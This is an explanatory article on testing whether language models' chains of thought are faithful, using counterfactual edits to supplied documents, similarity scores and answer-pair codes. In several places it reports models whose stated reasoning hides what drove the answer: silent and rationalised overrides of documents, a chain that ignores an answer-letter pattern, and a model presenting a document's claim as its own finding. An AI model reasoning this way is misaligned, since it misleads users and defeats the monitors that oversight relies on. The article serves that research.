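# Measuring chain-of-thought faithfulness by changing the context

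## What the test compares and what faithfulness means

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it gives an answer. A chain is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the answer. Researchers can't judge faithfulness from the text alone, so they look for indirect evidence. One test applies to models that answer questions from supplied documents. Researchers change a fact in the documents, generate the reasoning again several times, and count how many of the new chains still resemble the original.

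### Chains of thought and their readers

If a user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model might write that it needs the third side, use the Pythagorean theorem to get √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, and add the three sides to reach 30 cm. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce chain-of-thought reasoning. Researchers first developed the technique to raise accuracy, since models often do better on a problem when they split it into smaller ones. Some models write a chain of thought only when asked, while "reasoning models" do so by default.

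A chain also looks like an explanation, and many people use it as one. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that build on chains of thought and estimated that 244 of them treat the chain as a way of interpreting the model. The share was higher among papers on medical AI (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27). Jeripity Venkata (2026) points out in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind* that safety monitoring, auditing and human review of model decisions all depend on the assumption that the stated reasoning matches the real process. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but misclassifies them as a static sign. The chain reads "no obstacles ahead", and the engineers look for the wrong fault.

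### Context and stored knowledge

Suppose a model receives the question "In which country was the author of *Don Quixote* born?" and a short context stating that Miguel de Cervantes wrote *Don Quixote*, that he was born in Spain, and that the book appeared in 1605. A typical chain of thought would identify Cervantes as the author, take his birthplace from the context and conclude "Spain".

A researcher can edit the context in two ways. Replacing Spain with Portugal is a relevant edit, because it changes the answer that the context supports. Replacing 1605 with 1621 is an irrelevant edit, because the author's birthplace doesn't depend on the publication date. Either edit produces a counterfactual context, which is a copy of the original with only one fact changed.

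Many models could answer this question without any context because they learned about Cervantes in training. Papers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The original context and the parametric knowledge both lead to Spain, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. The relevant edit makes the two conflict. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this context-memory conflict. It uses the term intra-memory conflict for contradictions within the training data, which can make a model's answers unstable even when the prompt contains nothing false.

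It is hard to predict whether a model will answer from memory or from the context. In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often, but the rate differed widely between model families, and rephrasing the question alone could change it by tens of percentage points. A fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) elaborating on the false claim made every model more likely to give the false answer.

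Fouilhé and colleagues also measured what each model could recall when nothing in the prompt contradicted it. Several of the smaller models could not name a single author in the set of questions about books. Their low rate of memorised answers under conflict is therefore little evidence that they preferred the context, since they had no stored answer to give. A *Don Quixote* test needs the same check, because an answer of "Portugal" could come from a model that set its stored knowledge aside or from one that had none. Models usually follow the context when they are given a single document and nothing prompts them to recall their own answer first. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed the document in 94 to 100 per cent of such cases.

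### Why the same prompt gives different chains

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this pick as a weighted random draw controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero the software picks the most likely token, and above zero it can also pick less likely ones. Because each token depends on those before it, one early difference can change the rest of a chain. One run on the *Don Quixote* question might open with the author's name and another with the publication date.

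Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but does not reliably remove it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The responses differ because computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a shared server, the order can change with the number of requests the server handles at once.

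Such differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two candidates are almost equally probable. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show two runs on the same question at the point where their outputs diverge. "Know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in the first run, while in the second "have" was narrowly ahead, at 46.65 per cent to 46.64. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes intentional randomness, which comes from the sampling method, from implementation randomness, which comes from the computing system.

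*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reasoning model defines a distribution over many possible chains, so researchers have to sample repeatedly to learn what influences the outcome. If a researcher generates one chain before an edit and one after, any difference between them could come from the edit or from ordinary variation. Researchers can separate the two by resampling, which means generating several chains from the same prompt.

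### Turning a chain into a vector

Two chains seldom match word for word, even when they make the same argument, so the test needs a looser comparison. A separate model called an encoder converts each chain into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred long. Training adjusts the encoder so that texts with similar meanings receive vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two vectors *a* and *b* align:

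cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Cosine similarity always lies between -1 and 1, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at a right angle.

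In Jeripity Venkata's measurements, chains that the same model wrote about unrelated questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.14, while two chains about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer, scored 0.916. Both mentioned his comet discoveries and guitar teaching, but one accepted a document's false claim that he was a politician and the other rejected it. Two chains with a high cosine similarity therefore share most of their content but can still reach opposite conclusions. The same problem could affect the *Don Quixote* example, since a chain ending with "Spain" and one ending with "Portugal" may differ by only a word or two.

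### The test in five steps

The procedure comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*. They designed it to improve answers rather than to audit reasoning. Their method ranks candidate answers by an estimate of how strongly the question itself, as opposed to the model's internal bias, leads to each one, and the share of matching chains is one term in that estimate. Taken on its own and applied to the example, this part of the method runs as follows:

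1. Generate an original chain from the question and the unchanged context.
2. Edit the context, for instance by replacing Spain with Portugal.
3. Generate several new chains from the same question and the edited context.
4. Encode the original chain and the new ones as vectors, and compute the cosine similarity between the original and each new chain.
5. Count the new chains whose similarity reaches a chosen threshold. Their share of all the new chains is the consistency score.

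If 2 out of 10 new chains reach the threshold, the score is 0.2. In the full version, Zhao and colleagues generate 30 original chains, sort them into five clusters, and keep the chain nearest the centre of each cluster. They also have the model pick the five names or other entities most relevant to the question, and they replace these in combinations of four.

Zhao and colleagues describe a new chain that scores above the threshold as "logically consistent" with the original. That description is generous, because the score measures how closely the chains resemble each other, as the two chains about Seki show. Their method also compares the final answers in a separate step, so it can detect a chain that resembles the original but reaches a different answer.

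### What faithfulness means

The standard definition of faithfulness comes from research on explaining model predictions that predates the current use of chains of thought. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a wrong account of how the model made the prediction, and they suggest that this may be the worst case. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes and a strict standard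 would therefore fail every method on some input.

The definition is hard to apply because nobody has a readable record of the true process to compare with the chain. Han, Lee and Do (2026) note in *RFEval* that a complete account would have to interpret things like every activation value, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. They also say that the field has no consensus definition, and they use a proxy based on the model's observable behaviour. The consistency score is also a proxy, and it relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. They think this assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it.

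People easily confuse faithfulness with other properties, especially plausibility. A chain that cites the context for Cervantes's birthplace would sound just as plausible if the model had recalled Spain from training without using the context. Barez and colleagues cite a real case in which experimenters arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter on later questions, but their chains gave other reasons and never mentioned the pattern.

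A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the chain is faithful either. Barez and colleagues describe a chain that gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses the right value, 13, to compute the perimeter without mentioning a correction, so the written steps do not lead to the correct answer. A model can also reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want correct-answer labels kept out of the evaluation altogether. Han and colleagues tested 12 models and, after controlling for model and task, found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between accuracy and their measure of faithfulness.

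Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires a faithful chain to be procedurally correct. A chain that accurately reports a mistake in the model's reasoning would meet Jacovi and Goldberg's definition but not this one. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition suits the context test better, because comparing chains before and after an edit doesn't measure whether their steps are correct.

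Context-following depends only on the answer, so a model that answers "Portugal" after the relevant edit has followed the context, whatever its chain contains. If the chain reads "Cervantes is well known to have been Portuguese", it is unfaithful on that point because it attributes to general knowledge something that came from the document. Another model might note the document's claim, recall that Cervantes came from Alcalá de Henares in Spain, and answer "Spain". Its chain may be faithful even though the model did not follow the context. Jeripity Venkata measures the two separately, first labelling each answer as following or resisting the document, then checking whether the chain credits the document.

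The term self-consistency has two meanings. Zhao and colleagues use it for a voting method that samples several chains and selects the most frequent answer. In their example, which is a question about an actress's middle name, three of five chains gave "Jaret" and two gave the correct "Marie", so the method selected the wrong name. Agreement among answers also doesn't show whether the chains are faithful, since ten chains could all end in "Spain" and all be wrong about where the answer came from.

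Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, use the term more broadly, to mean that related inputs should lead to suitably related outputs. The output should sometimes stay the same (invariance), as when 1605 changes to 1621, and sometimes change with the input (equivariance), as when Spain becomes Portugal. They treat chain faithfulness as a special case, in which the model's behaviour on a changed input has to match what its chain implied. A model's answers could stay the same or change as they should even if its chains imply different behaviour.

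In causal inference, "faithfulness" has an unrelated meaning. Researchers in that field draw graphs whose arrows stand for causes, and they often assume that two variables are statistically independent only where the graph's structure implies it. They call this assumption faithfulness. It fails when two effects cancel out, for instance when a drug raises blood pressure by one route and lowers it by the same amount through another, so that the data show no link between the drug and blood pressure. Zhao and colleagues list this sense of the term among the background concepts for their causal graphs, a few pages before they describe the comparison of chains. Using the term in this sense does not imply that a chain with a high or low score reflects how the model reached its answer.

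## Deciding in advance what a faithful chain should do

Researchers can interpret a consistency score only once they have stated what the edit should do. Suppose 9 of 10 new chains about *Don Quixote* match the original, giving a score of 0.9. That is a good result after the irrelevant edit, which changes 1605 to 1621. After the relevant edit, which changes Spain to Portugal, the same score could mean that the model didn't use the document.

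### Tests with an expected result

Software testers routinely decide what result to expect before they run a test. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted this practice to language software. In an invariance test, the program's output should stay the same after the input changes. In a directional expectation test, the output should change in a specified way. They tried both on Google's commercial tool for rating the sentiment of text. Switching the place names in tweets about airlines should not affect the rating, but the tool failed 20.8 per cent of these tests. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame." should not make the rating more positive, but it did in 34.6 per cent of cases. Nobody had to label the tweets, because each test only compares the outputs before and after the change.

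An irrelevant edit to the context tests for invariance. The answer should still be "Spain" and the argument should stay the same, except that a chain that mentions the publication date should now give it as 1621. Passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model that never used the document would also pass.

A relevant edit is a directional test. If the model relies on the context, both the birthplace in its chain and its answer should change, and if it relies on stored knowledge, neither should. A reader can predict the result from the original chain. After reading "the document gives his birthplace as Spain", they would expect the answer to the edited version to be "Portugal". If the chain instead reads "Cervantes famously came from Alcalá de Henares", they would expect "Spain" again.

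*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses this kind of prediction to measure faithfulness. A second model, the simulator, reads the original question, chain and answer, then predicts what the first model will answer when the question changes. Hase and Potts count the chain as faithful if the prediction is correct. The simulator also predicts the answer without seeing the chain, and comparing the two predictions shows whether the chain helped or misled it.

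Zhao and colleagues do not set an expected answer for each edit. If a new chain reaches the similarity threshold, they score it 1 when its answer differs from the original, which they call "adaptive reasoning", and 0 when the answer is the same. Any different answer scores 1, so "France" would count as much as "Portugal". This may be good enough for ranking candidate answers, but someone auditing the reasoning needs to know which answer the edited context supports.

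### The form of an argument and its facts

Under that rule, a chain does best when it resembles the original but leads to a different answer, which is what a good chain does after a relevant edit. The original might read "Cervantes wrote *Don Quixote*. He was born in Spain. The answer is Spain." If the edit changes his birthplace to Portugal, the new chain should make the same argument, from author to birthplace to answer, with Portugal in place of Spain.

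Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, draw a similar distinction between "language templates" and "bridging objects". One of their examples asks for the grandchild of Dambar Shah. In the chain, Dambar Shah was the father of Krishna Shah, whose child was Rudra Shah. The names are the bridging objects, and the words connecting them, such as "was the father of", are the template.

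A model can produce a sensible chain of reasoning without much help from its prompt. Wang and colleagues gave InstructGPT arithmetic examples whose reasoning steps did not support their answers, then asked it to solve new problems. It solved 39.5 per cent of them, compared with 48.5 per cent after valid examples and 15.4 per cent after examples with no reasoning. Its chains looked much the same after valid and invalid examples, and nearly all its correct answers followed from sound steps. The researchers suggest that models learn most of this ability in training and that the examples mainly show them what format to use. An orderly argument about an author and his birthplace is therefore little evidence that the model used the document.

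Cosine similarity combines form and facts in one number, and most of the words in a chain like this belong to the form. The researcher therefore has to check the key fact separately, and should choose it before reading the new chains. For example, both chains about Tsutomu Seki give the same biography, including his comets and his guitar teaching, but they treat the claim that he was a politician differently. In one, the model allowed that another Seki might be a politician, and in the other it wrote that the claim did not fit what it knew. In the *Don Quixote* test, the key fact is the birthplace that the model adopts in its chain, though the chain may mention others.

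### Four outcomes of a relevant edit

After changing Spain to Portugal in the document, the researcher checks whether the key fact in the chain changed and whether the answer changed, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Birthplace adopted in the chain | Final answer | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Portugal | The model relied on the context, and the chain reflects this | The model took the answer directly from the context and wrote the chain to fit |
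| Spain | Portugal | Something other than the written argument produced the answer | The prompt told the model to answer from the document, whatever it believed |
| Portugal | Spain | Stored knowledge overrode the written argument | The scoring software misread the answer |
| Spain | Spain | The model relied on stored knowledge | The edited document still contains a clue pointing to Spain |

When both the chain and the answer change to Portugal, the model has followed the context, but it may still have settled on the answer first and written the chain to fit. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, describe the same difficulty in arithmetic. Their consistency-based definition counts an output as faithful only if both the reasoning step and the solution are correct. They trained small models on lines such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 −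 19 → 96, in a number system that wraps around at 97, so that −1 becomes 96. A model could work out 96 from the middle step or directly from the first expression, and the line would look identical. To tell which, they replaced the middle step with a wrong one and checked whether the solution changed with it. It usually did when the training data contained few errors, but above a critical error rate the models increasingly ignored the step.

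A model can also adopt the document's claim in its chain but misstate the claim's source. Jeripity Venkata asked Llama 4 Maverick about The Hague and supplied a document that placed it in Douglas County. The model wrote that it had found a village of that name in Douglas County, Nebraska, but no such village exists. The chain and the answer both agreed with the document, but the model presented the claim as its own finding.

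If the chain concludes "Spain" but the answer is "Portugal", the written argument does not lead to the answer. This seems rare. In a search of 2,263 responses that followed a false document, Jeripity Venkata confirmed one case, in which Gemini concluded that the document was wrong and then gave the document's answer. An instruction to answer only from the document could produce the same combination without the chain being unfaithful, particularly if the chain mentions the instruction. The software around the model matters too. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026) shows that a model that receives a finished chain and conflicting evidence may follow either one.

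The opposite combination, with Portugal in the chain and "Spain" as the answer, suggests that the model set its written reasoning aside at the last step. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) classify the chains that models write before summarising a document, and they include a similar pattern, in which the model commits to reporting the document as written but then changes the claim in its summary. They consider this the most alarming pattern for anyone trying to interpret a model, because the model's stated intention contradicts what it does. Before concluding that a model set its reasoning aside in the *Don Quixote* example, a researcher should read the full response, because software that looks for country names could extract "Spain" from "Portugal, not Spain".

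### When neither the chain nor the answer changes

Three quite different chains can keep both the birthplace and the answer as Spain:

- "The document gives Portugal, but Cervantes was born in Alcalá de Henares, so the answer is Spain."
- "Cervantes wrote *Don Quixote*. He was born in Spain."
- "According to the document, Cervantes was born in Spain."

The chain that rejects the document may well be faithful, because it mentions the conflict. The chain that repeats Spain without comment is suspect. The model may have recalled the birthplace and never used the document, in which case the chain is accurate but incomplete, or it may have detected the conflict and left it out. The chain that attributes Spain to the document is worse. The document now gives Portugal, so the attribution is false unless the edit missed another mention of Spain.

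The consistency score could rank these chains in the wrong order. The two suspect chains may match the original almost word for word, while the open rejection has an extra clause about Portugal that could put it below the threshold.

Zahraei and colleagues draw a related distinction between kinds of override in their summarisation experiment. They wrote 940 pairs of documents from shared templates, with one document in each pair making a claim the model should agree with and the other making a conflicting claim. In a transparent override, the model states in its chain that the claim is false and that it will flag the claim. In a silent override, the model discusses structure or style in its chain and never considers whether the claim is true. In a rationalised override, the model argues that the document is misinformation and declines to report it. Rationalised overrides made up 65.1 per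 cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's chains, while GPT-4o's most common failure was the silent override.

Zahraei and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean reporting the document accurately, so both kinds of override fail their test. The two could be judged differently under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, because a rationalised override gives a reason for departing from the document, which may be the real one, while a silent override gives the reader no sign of the departure. Zahraei and colleagues still consider the rationalised kind more dangerous in practice, because the reasoning looks responsible to a monitor even though the model has replaced the summary with a safety evaluation.

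A chain can be faithful whether or not the model should have trusted the document. Hase and Potts take no position on which evidence a model ought to use. One of their tests adds a cue to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". Their training rewards chains that mention the cue's influence when it changed the answer and do not claim any influence when it had none. The model can keep deferring to the professor as long as its chain reflects this.

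### Recording answers in pairs

Latent reasoning models leave no chain to inspect, because they carry out intermediate steps in hidden states, which are lists of numbers inside the network, instead of writing them as text. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tested such models partly by comparing their answers before and after an edit. Each question in their dataset, ProsQA, contains statements of the form "Every X is a Y" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. The researchers changed one statement so that the other category became correct, and verified the new answer with a search algorithm. They could do this for 405 of 500 questions.

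A stands for the answer that is correct before the edit, B for the one that is correct after it, and O for any other answer. A two-letter code gives the model's answer before the edit followed by its answer after it. In the *Don Quixote* test, A is Spain and B is Portugal. The table below uses these codes for two imaginary models, each tested on 100 such pairs of questions.

| Code | Answer before the edit | Answer after the edit | Model X | Model Y |
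|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | Spain | Portugal | 40 | 45 |
| AA | Spain | Spain | 8 | 43 |
| AO | Spain | Another answer | 2 | 2 |
| BA | Portugal | Spain | 5 | 2 |
| BB | Portugal | Portugal | 15 | 3 |
| OA, OB or OO | Another answer | Any answer | 30 | 5 |

Jin and colleagues calculate two rates from these codes:

contrast consistency = AB / all pairs

counterfactual responsiveness = AB / (AB + AA + AO)

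Model X has a contrast consistency of 40/100 = 0.40 and a counterfactual responsiveness of 40/50 = 0.80. Model Y scores 45/100 = 0.45 and 45/90 = 0.50. Y has a slightly higher contrast consistency because it answered 90 per cent of the original questions correctly, compared with 50 per cent for X, even though it kept its old answer in almost half the pairs where it was right at first. Contrast consistency cannot exceed accuracy on the original questions, so it mixes the ability to answer with the tendency to respond to the edit.

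Counterfactual responsiveness removes much of this effect by counting only the pairs in which the model was right before the edit. It also excludes the 15 BB pairs, in which Model X answered the edited question correctly but had given the same answer before the edit. These pairs are no evidence that it responded to the change.

Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) introduced contrast consistency in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A model gets credit only if it correctly answers every question in a group of closely related ones. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) gives the example of two questions, one asking whether the plant genus Marsilea or Brabejum has more species and the other asking which has fewer. A model that has merely learned to associate "Marsilea" with "more" should fail the pair. Contrast consistency is easy to confuse with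 the consistency score, but it requires a model to change its answer, whereas the consistency score is high when the model's chains stay similar.

Earlier research on conflicts between documents and memory also left out questions that the model got wrong at first. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) edited a passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan, instead of Germany, in 1917. They sorted the new answers into original, substitute and other, which correspond to AA, AB and AO. Their memorization ratio, AA / (AA + AB), is 0.17 for Model X and 0.49 for Model Y. This ratio omits the AO pairs, but they found that their models often gave some other, usually incorrect, answer after an edit. A large AO count suggests that the edit disrupted the model, rather than that the model relied on its memory.

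Restricting the count in this way can skew comparisons between models. Model X's score covers 50 questions and Model Y's covers 90, and X's 50 may be easier. Jin and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on all the edited questions.

Their results show that accuracy can rise while responsiveness falls sharply. They tracked a small GPT-2 model during training with a method that gradually replaces written steps with hidden states. After 15 passes through the training data, the model had 220 AB pairs and 41 AA pairs, and its accuracy on the original questions was 79.5 per cent. After 48 passes, accuracy had risen to 96.5 per cent, but the model had only 65 AB pairs and 326 AA pairs. Counterfactual responsiveness had fallen from about 0.68 to 0.17. A version trained to write out its reasoning reached a responsiveness of 0.725.

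The edited questions might have confused the model, so the researchers also made edits that did not change the correct answer. On the same 345 questions, the model was right 96.81 per cent of the time after these edits and 20.87 per cent of the time after edits that changed the answer. Editing the text was not enough to make the model fail, although a model that ignored every edit would also do well when the correct answer stayed the same.

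The codes record only the answers, so they cannot show whether a written chain is faithful. A *Don Quixote* pair coded AB or AA could have either Spain or Portugal in its new chain. Jin and colleagues also caution that a model may achieve high responsiveness through shortcuts. A model that copied whichever country appeared next to the word "born" would get AB on the *Don Quixote* question without working out who wrote the book.

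## Changing the evidence without spoiling the test

A prediction holds only if the edit changes the intended fact and no other evidence. This is easy in the *Don Quixote* example, where the context is only three short statements. A real document might also call Cervantes "the Spanish novelist" or describe his childhood in Alcalá de Henares. If a researcher replaces only the word "Spain", the edited document supports both answers, so a chain that ends in "Spain" is no longer a sign that the model relied on memory.

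### Replacing the answer

The simplest method replaces the answer everywhere it appears in the passage. Longpre and colleagues automated this for questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or location. One such question was "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", and its original answer was Saint Peter. They tried several kinds of substitute and had human raters check about 80 to 100 examples of each. The raters judged whether the substitute fitted the sentence grammatically, then marked the words in the passage that answered the question.

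| Substitute | Example | Judged grammatical | Raters marked the intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original passage) | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Entity of the same type and a chosen level of popularity | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Answer of a different type | the United Nations | 16% | Not measured |

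People missed the intended answer in 13 to 20 per cent of the edited passages, compared with 9 per cent of the originals. When a model gives an unexpected answer after an edit like this, the problem may be in the passage.

Replacing the answer in the context can show whether a model relies on the context or on memory, but not whether it worked through the earlier steps. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked to name the county containing Mark Dismore's birthplace. One paragraph described Greenfield as the seat of Hancock County, Indiana, and the model correctly answered "Hancock County". When asked where Dismore was born, however, it replied that the question was unanswerable. It had apparently just looked for a county. If a researcher replaced Hancock County with another county throughout the context, this model would probably give the new name and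 so appear to have followed every step.

### Replacing several relevant entities

Zhao and colleagues change several parts of the context at once. Their recipe has four steps:

1. The model lists the *T* entities in the context that are most relevant to the question, and each receives a weight according to its rank.
2. The model proposes a substitute for each entity. The substitute keeps the weight of the entity it replaces.
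3. The researcher makes *T* variants of the context. Each variant replaces every listed entity except one.
4. Each variant receives a weight of its own, which is the product of the weights of its replaced entities, divided by the sum of these products over all the variants.

Suppose the model ranks three entities instead of Zhao and colleagues' five: Cervantes with a weight of 0.5, Spain with 0.3 and 1605 with 0.2. It proposes Lope de Vega, Portugal and 1621 as substitutes. The three products add up to 0.31.

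| Left unchanged | Replaced | Product | Weight of the variant | Answer it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervantes | Spain, 1605 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.19 | Portugal |
| Spain | Cervantes, 1605 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.32 | Spain |
| 1605 | Cervantes, Spain | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.48 | Portugal |

The variant that leaves the least relevant entity unchanged gets the largest weight, because it replaces the most relevant ones. Each variant's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the weight of the entity it leaves unchanged, so one very small entity weight can give a single variant most of the influence. If the entity weights were 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the variant that leaves the third entity unchanged would get 0.83 of the total. Zhao and colleagues use these weights to combine the scores of the chains generated from each variant.

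The recipe can detect whether a chain is sensitive to the evidence in general, but it is poorly suited to finding which fact the chain depends on. Every variant in the example makes two changes, and with five entities every variant makes four. The variants also support different answers. In the second row, Lope de Vega wrote the book and was born in Spain, so a model that reads the edited context correctly should still answer "Spain", but Zhao and colleagues' rule would score that answer 0. An auditor would do better to change one fact at a time.

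*DeCoT* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method that also aims to improve answers, does change one entity at a time. The model extracts the five entities that appear most often in the context and suggests three similar substitutes for each, such as Mozart, Mahler and Wagner for Beethoven, which produces 15 edited contexts. Any one substitute may bring unexpected associations into the text, so the method averages over three to reduce the effect of those associations.

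One of Wu and colleagues' questions asks where a heavy metal band was formed, and describes the band only as a collaborator with the hip hop group Onyx on "Judgment Night". The context says that the band, Biohazard, was formed in Brooklyn, and also mentions an unrelated metal band from Jakarta. One chain correctly uses the sentence about Biohazard, while another uses the sentence about Jakarta. When Brooklyn is changed to Chicago in the context, the first chain's answer becomes "Chicago" and the second's stays "Jakarta". Wu and colleagues measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer falls after each edit, average this over the edits, and favour chains with a larger fall. When a chain uses the wrong sentence, confidence tends not to fall, because the edits don't affect the evidence the chain relies on.

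Frequency is only a rough guide to which entities matter. An article about *Don Quixote* might name Sancho Panza dozens of times and the author's birthplace once. The model may not count accurately either. One worked example in the DeCoT prompt uses a passage about a hotel in Jakarta, and its list of the "most frequently appeared" entities includes an apartment building and an actor that the passage mentions only once.

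Zhao and colleagues tested how much the choice of entities matters by running their method on Llama 3 with different ones. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaged over four datasets, F1 was 53.43 with the most relevant entities, 51.42 with random ones and 49.79 with the least relevant ones. Removing other parts of the method, such as the extra training of the encoder, lowered F1 by less than 1.5 points. F1 measures accuracy rather than faithfulness, but these results suggest that editing irrelevant entities gives less information about which chain to trust.

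### Replacing every link in the argument

Yun and colleagues replace the whole argument. They start from MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions with their intermediate questions and answers. A language model turns these into a series of links, each with a subject, a relation and an object. For *Don Quixote*, the links would be "*Don Quixote*, written by, Cervantes" and "Cervantes, born in, Spain".

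The model then generates a fictional replacement for each object and uses it as the subject of the next link, for example "*Don Quixote*, written by, Tomas Arvelo" and "Tomas Arvelo, born in, Veldoria". The relations and the subjects named in the question stay the same, so the original question still makes sense. Finally, the model rewrites the supporting paragraphs to fit the new facts, adjusting the grammar and structure as well as the names.

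A model can't recall an answer that somebody has just invented. When Yun and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-7B the questions without the paragraphs, none of the models' answers exactly matched the fictional ones. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the model used the context. The invented names can also help show which source the model used at each step. If a chain names Cervantes as the author and then gives Veldoria as the birthplace, the model probably used its memory for the first step and the document for the second.

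Both models did worse with the fictional paragraphs than with the factual ones. Exact matches fell from 59.08 to 50.86 per cent for Gemini and from 34.96 to 24.77 per cent for Qwen. Yun and colleagues attribute the fall to the difficulty of overriding memorised facts. The rewriting might also explain part of it, since the fictional paragraphs differ from the originals in style and structure. They acknowledge the related risk that the model writing the paragraphs may leave stylistic traces that other models can exploit.

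Replacing every link also changes most of the names in a good chain. If a researcher compares the new chain with the original by cosine similarity, the two may then score as less similar even if the argument is identical.

### Deleting a document

Deletion removes evidence without adding a false claim. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) applied it in *Bridge Evidence* to a search agent, a model that writes a query, reads the results and then decides what to search for next. One question was which political party the sixth governor of Hawaii belonged to. The first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent found the party by putting her name in its next query, so the first passage was essential even though it could not answer the question alone.

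The researchers ran the agent on 1,000 questions. They deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the search from that point, which gave 23,322 comparisons. They scored each deletion by its effect on the final answer, the results of the next query and the number of searches. They also gave each document, with the question, to a model that had seen nothing else. In 35.72 per cent of the comparisons, the agent did worse without the document even though the document had not helped the other model.

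That percentage needs careful interpretation because the other model benefited from only 3.3 per cent of the documents, so nearly every document that mattered to the agent was bound to fall into this group. The agent's final answers also improved slightly after a deletion, by an average of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that some of the damaging deletions merely sent the agent down a different path, as another small change might have done. Replaying the same searches with nothing deleted would show how much of the effect is ordinary variation.

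In the *Don Quixote* test, deletion can expose a false attribution. If the researcher deletes the statement about Cervantes's birthplace and the chain still reads "according to the document, Cervantes was born in Spain", the model has misreported its source. The answer alone would reveal little, because a model that first relied on the statement could answer "Spain" from memory after the deletion. Deletion also misses evidence that appears twice. After the agent learned Lingle's party from one passage, deleting a later passage with the same information made no difference.

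### Checking the edited pairs

Any edit is worth checking to make sure a competent reader would reach the intended answer from each version. Li and colleagues used a separate model, Gemma 3 27B, for this. They began with 1,246 questions from HotpotQA, another dataset of multi-step questions, and 973 from MuSiQue. For each question, Gemma proposed a different real entity of the same type as the answer, and the researchers substituted it for every occurrence of the answer in the supporting paragraphs, including the titles.

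Software then rejected edits likely to fail. It removed a pair if the substitute already appeared in the context, if the substitute and the original answer overlapped, or if the edited text still contained the original answer or a known alias. It also checked for surnames left behind after the full name was removed. These checks left 942 pairs from HotpotQA and 674 from MuSiQue.

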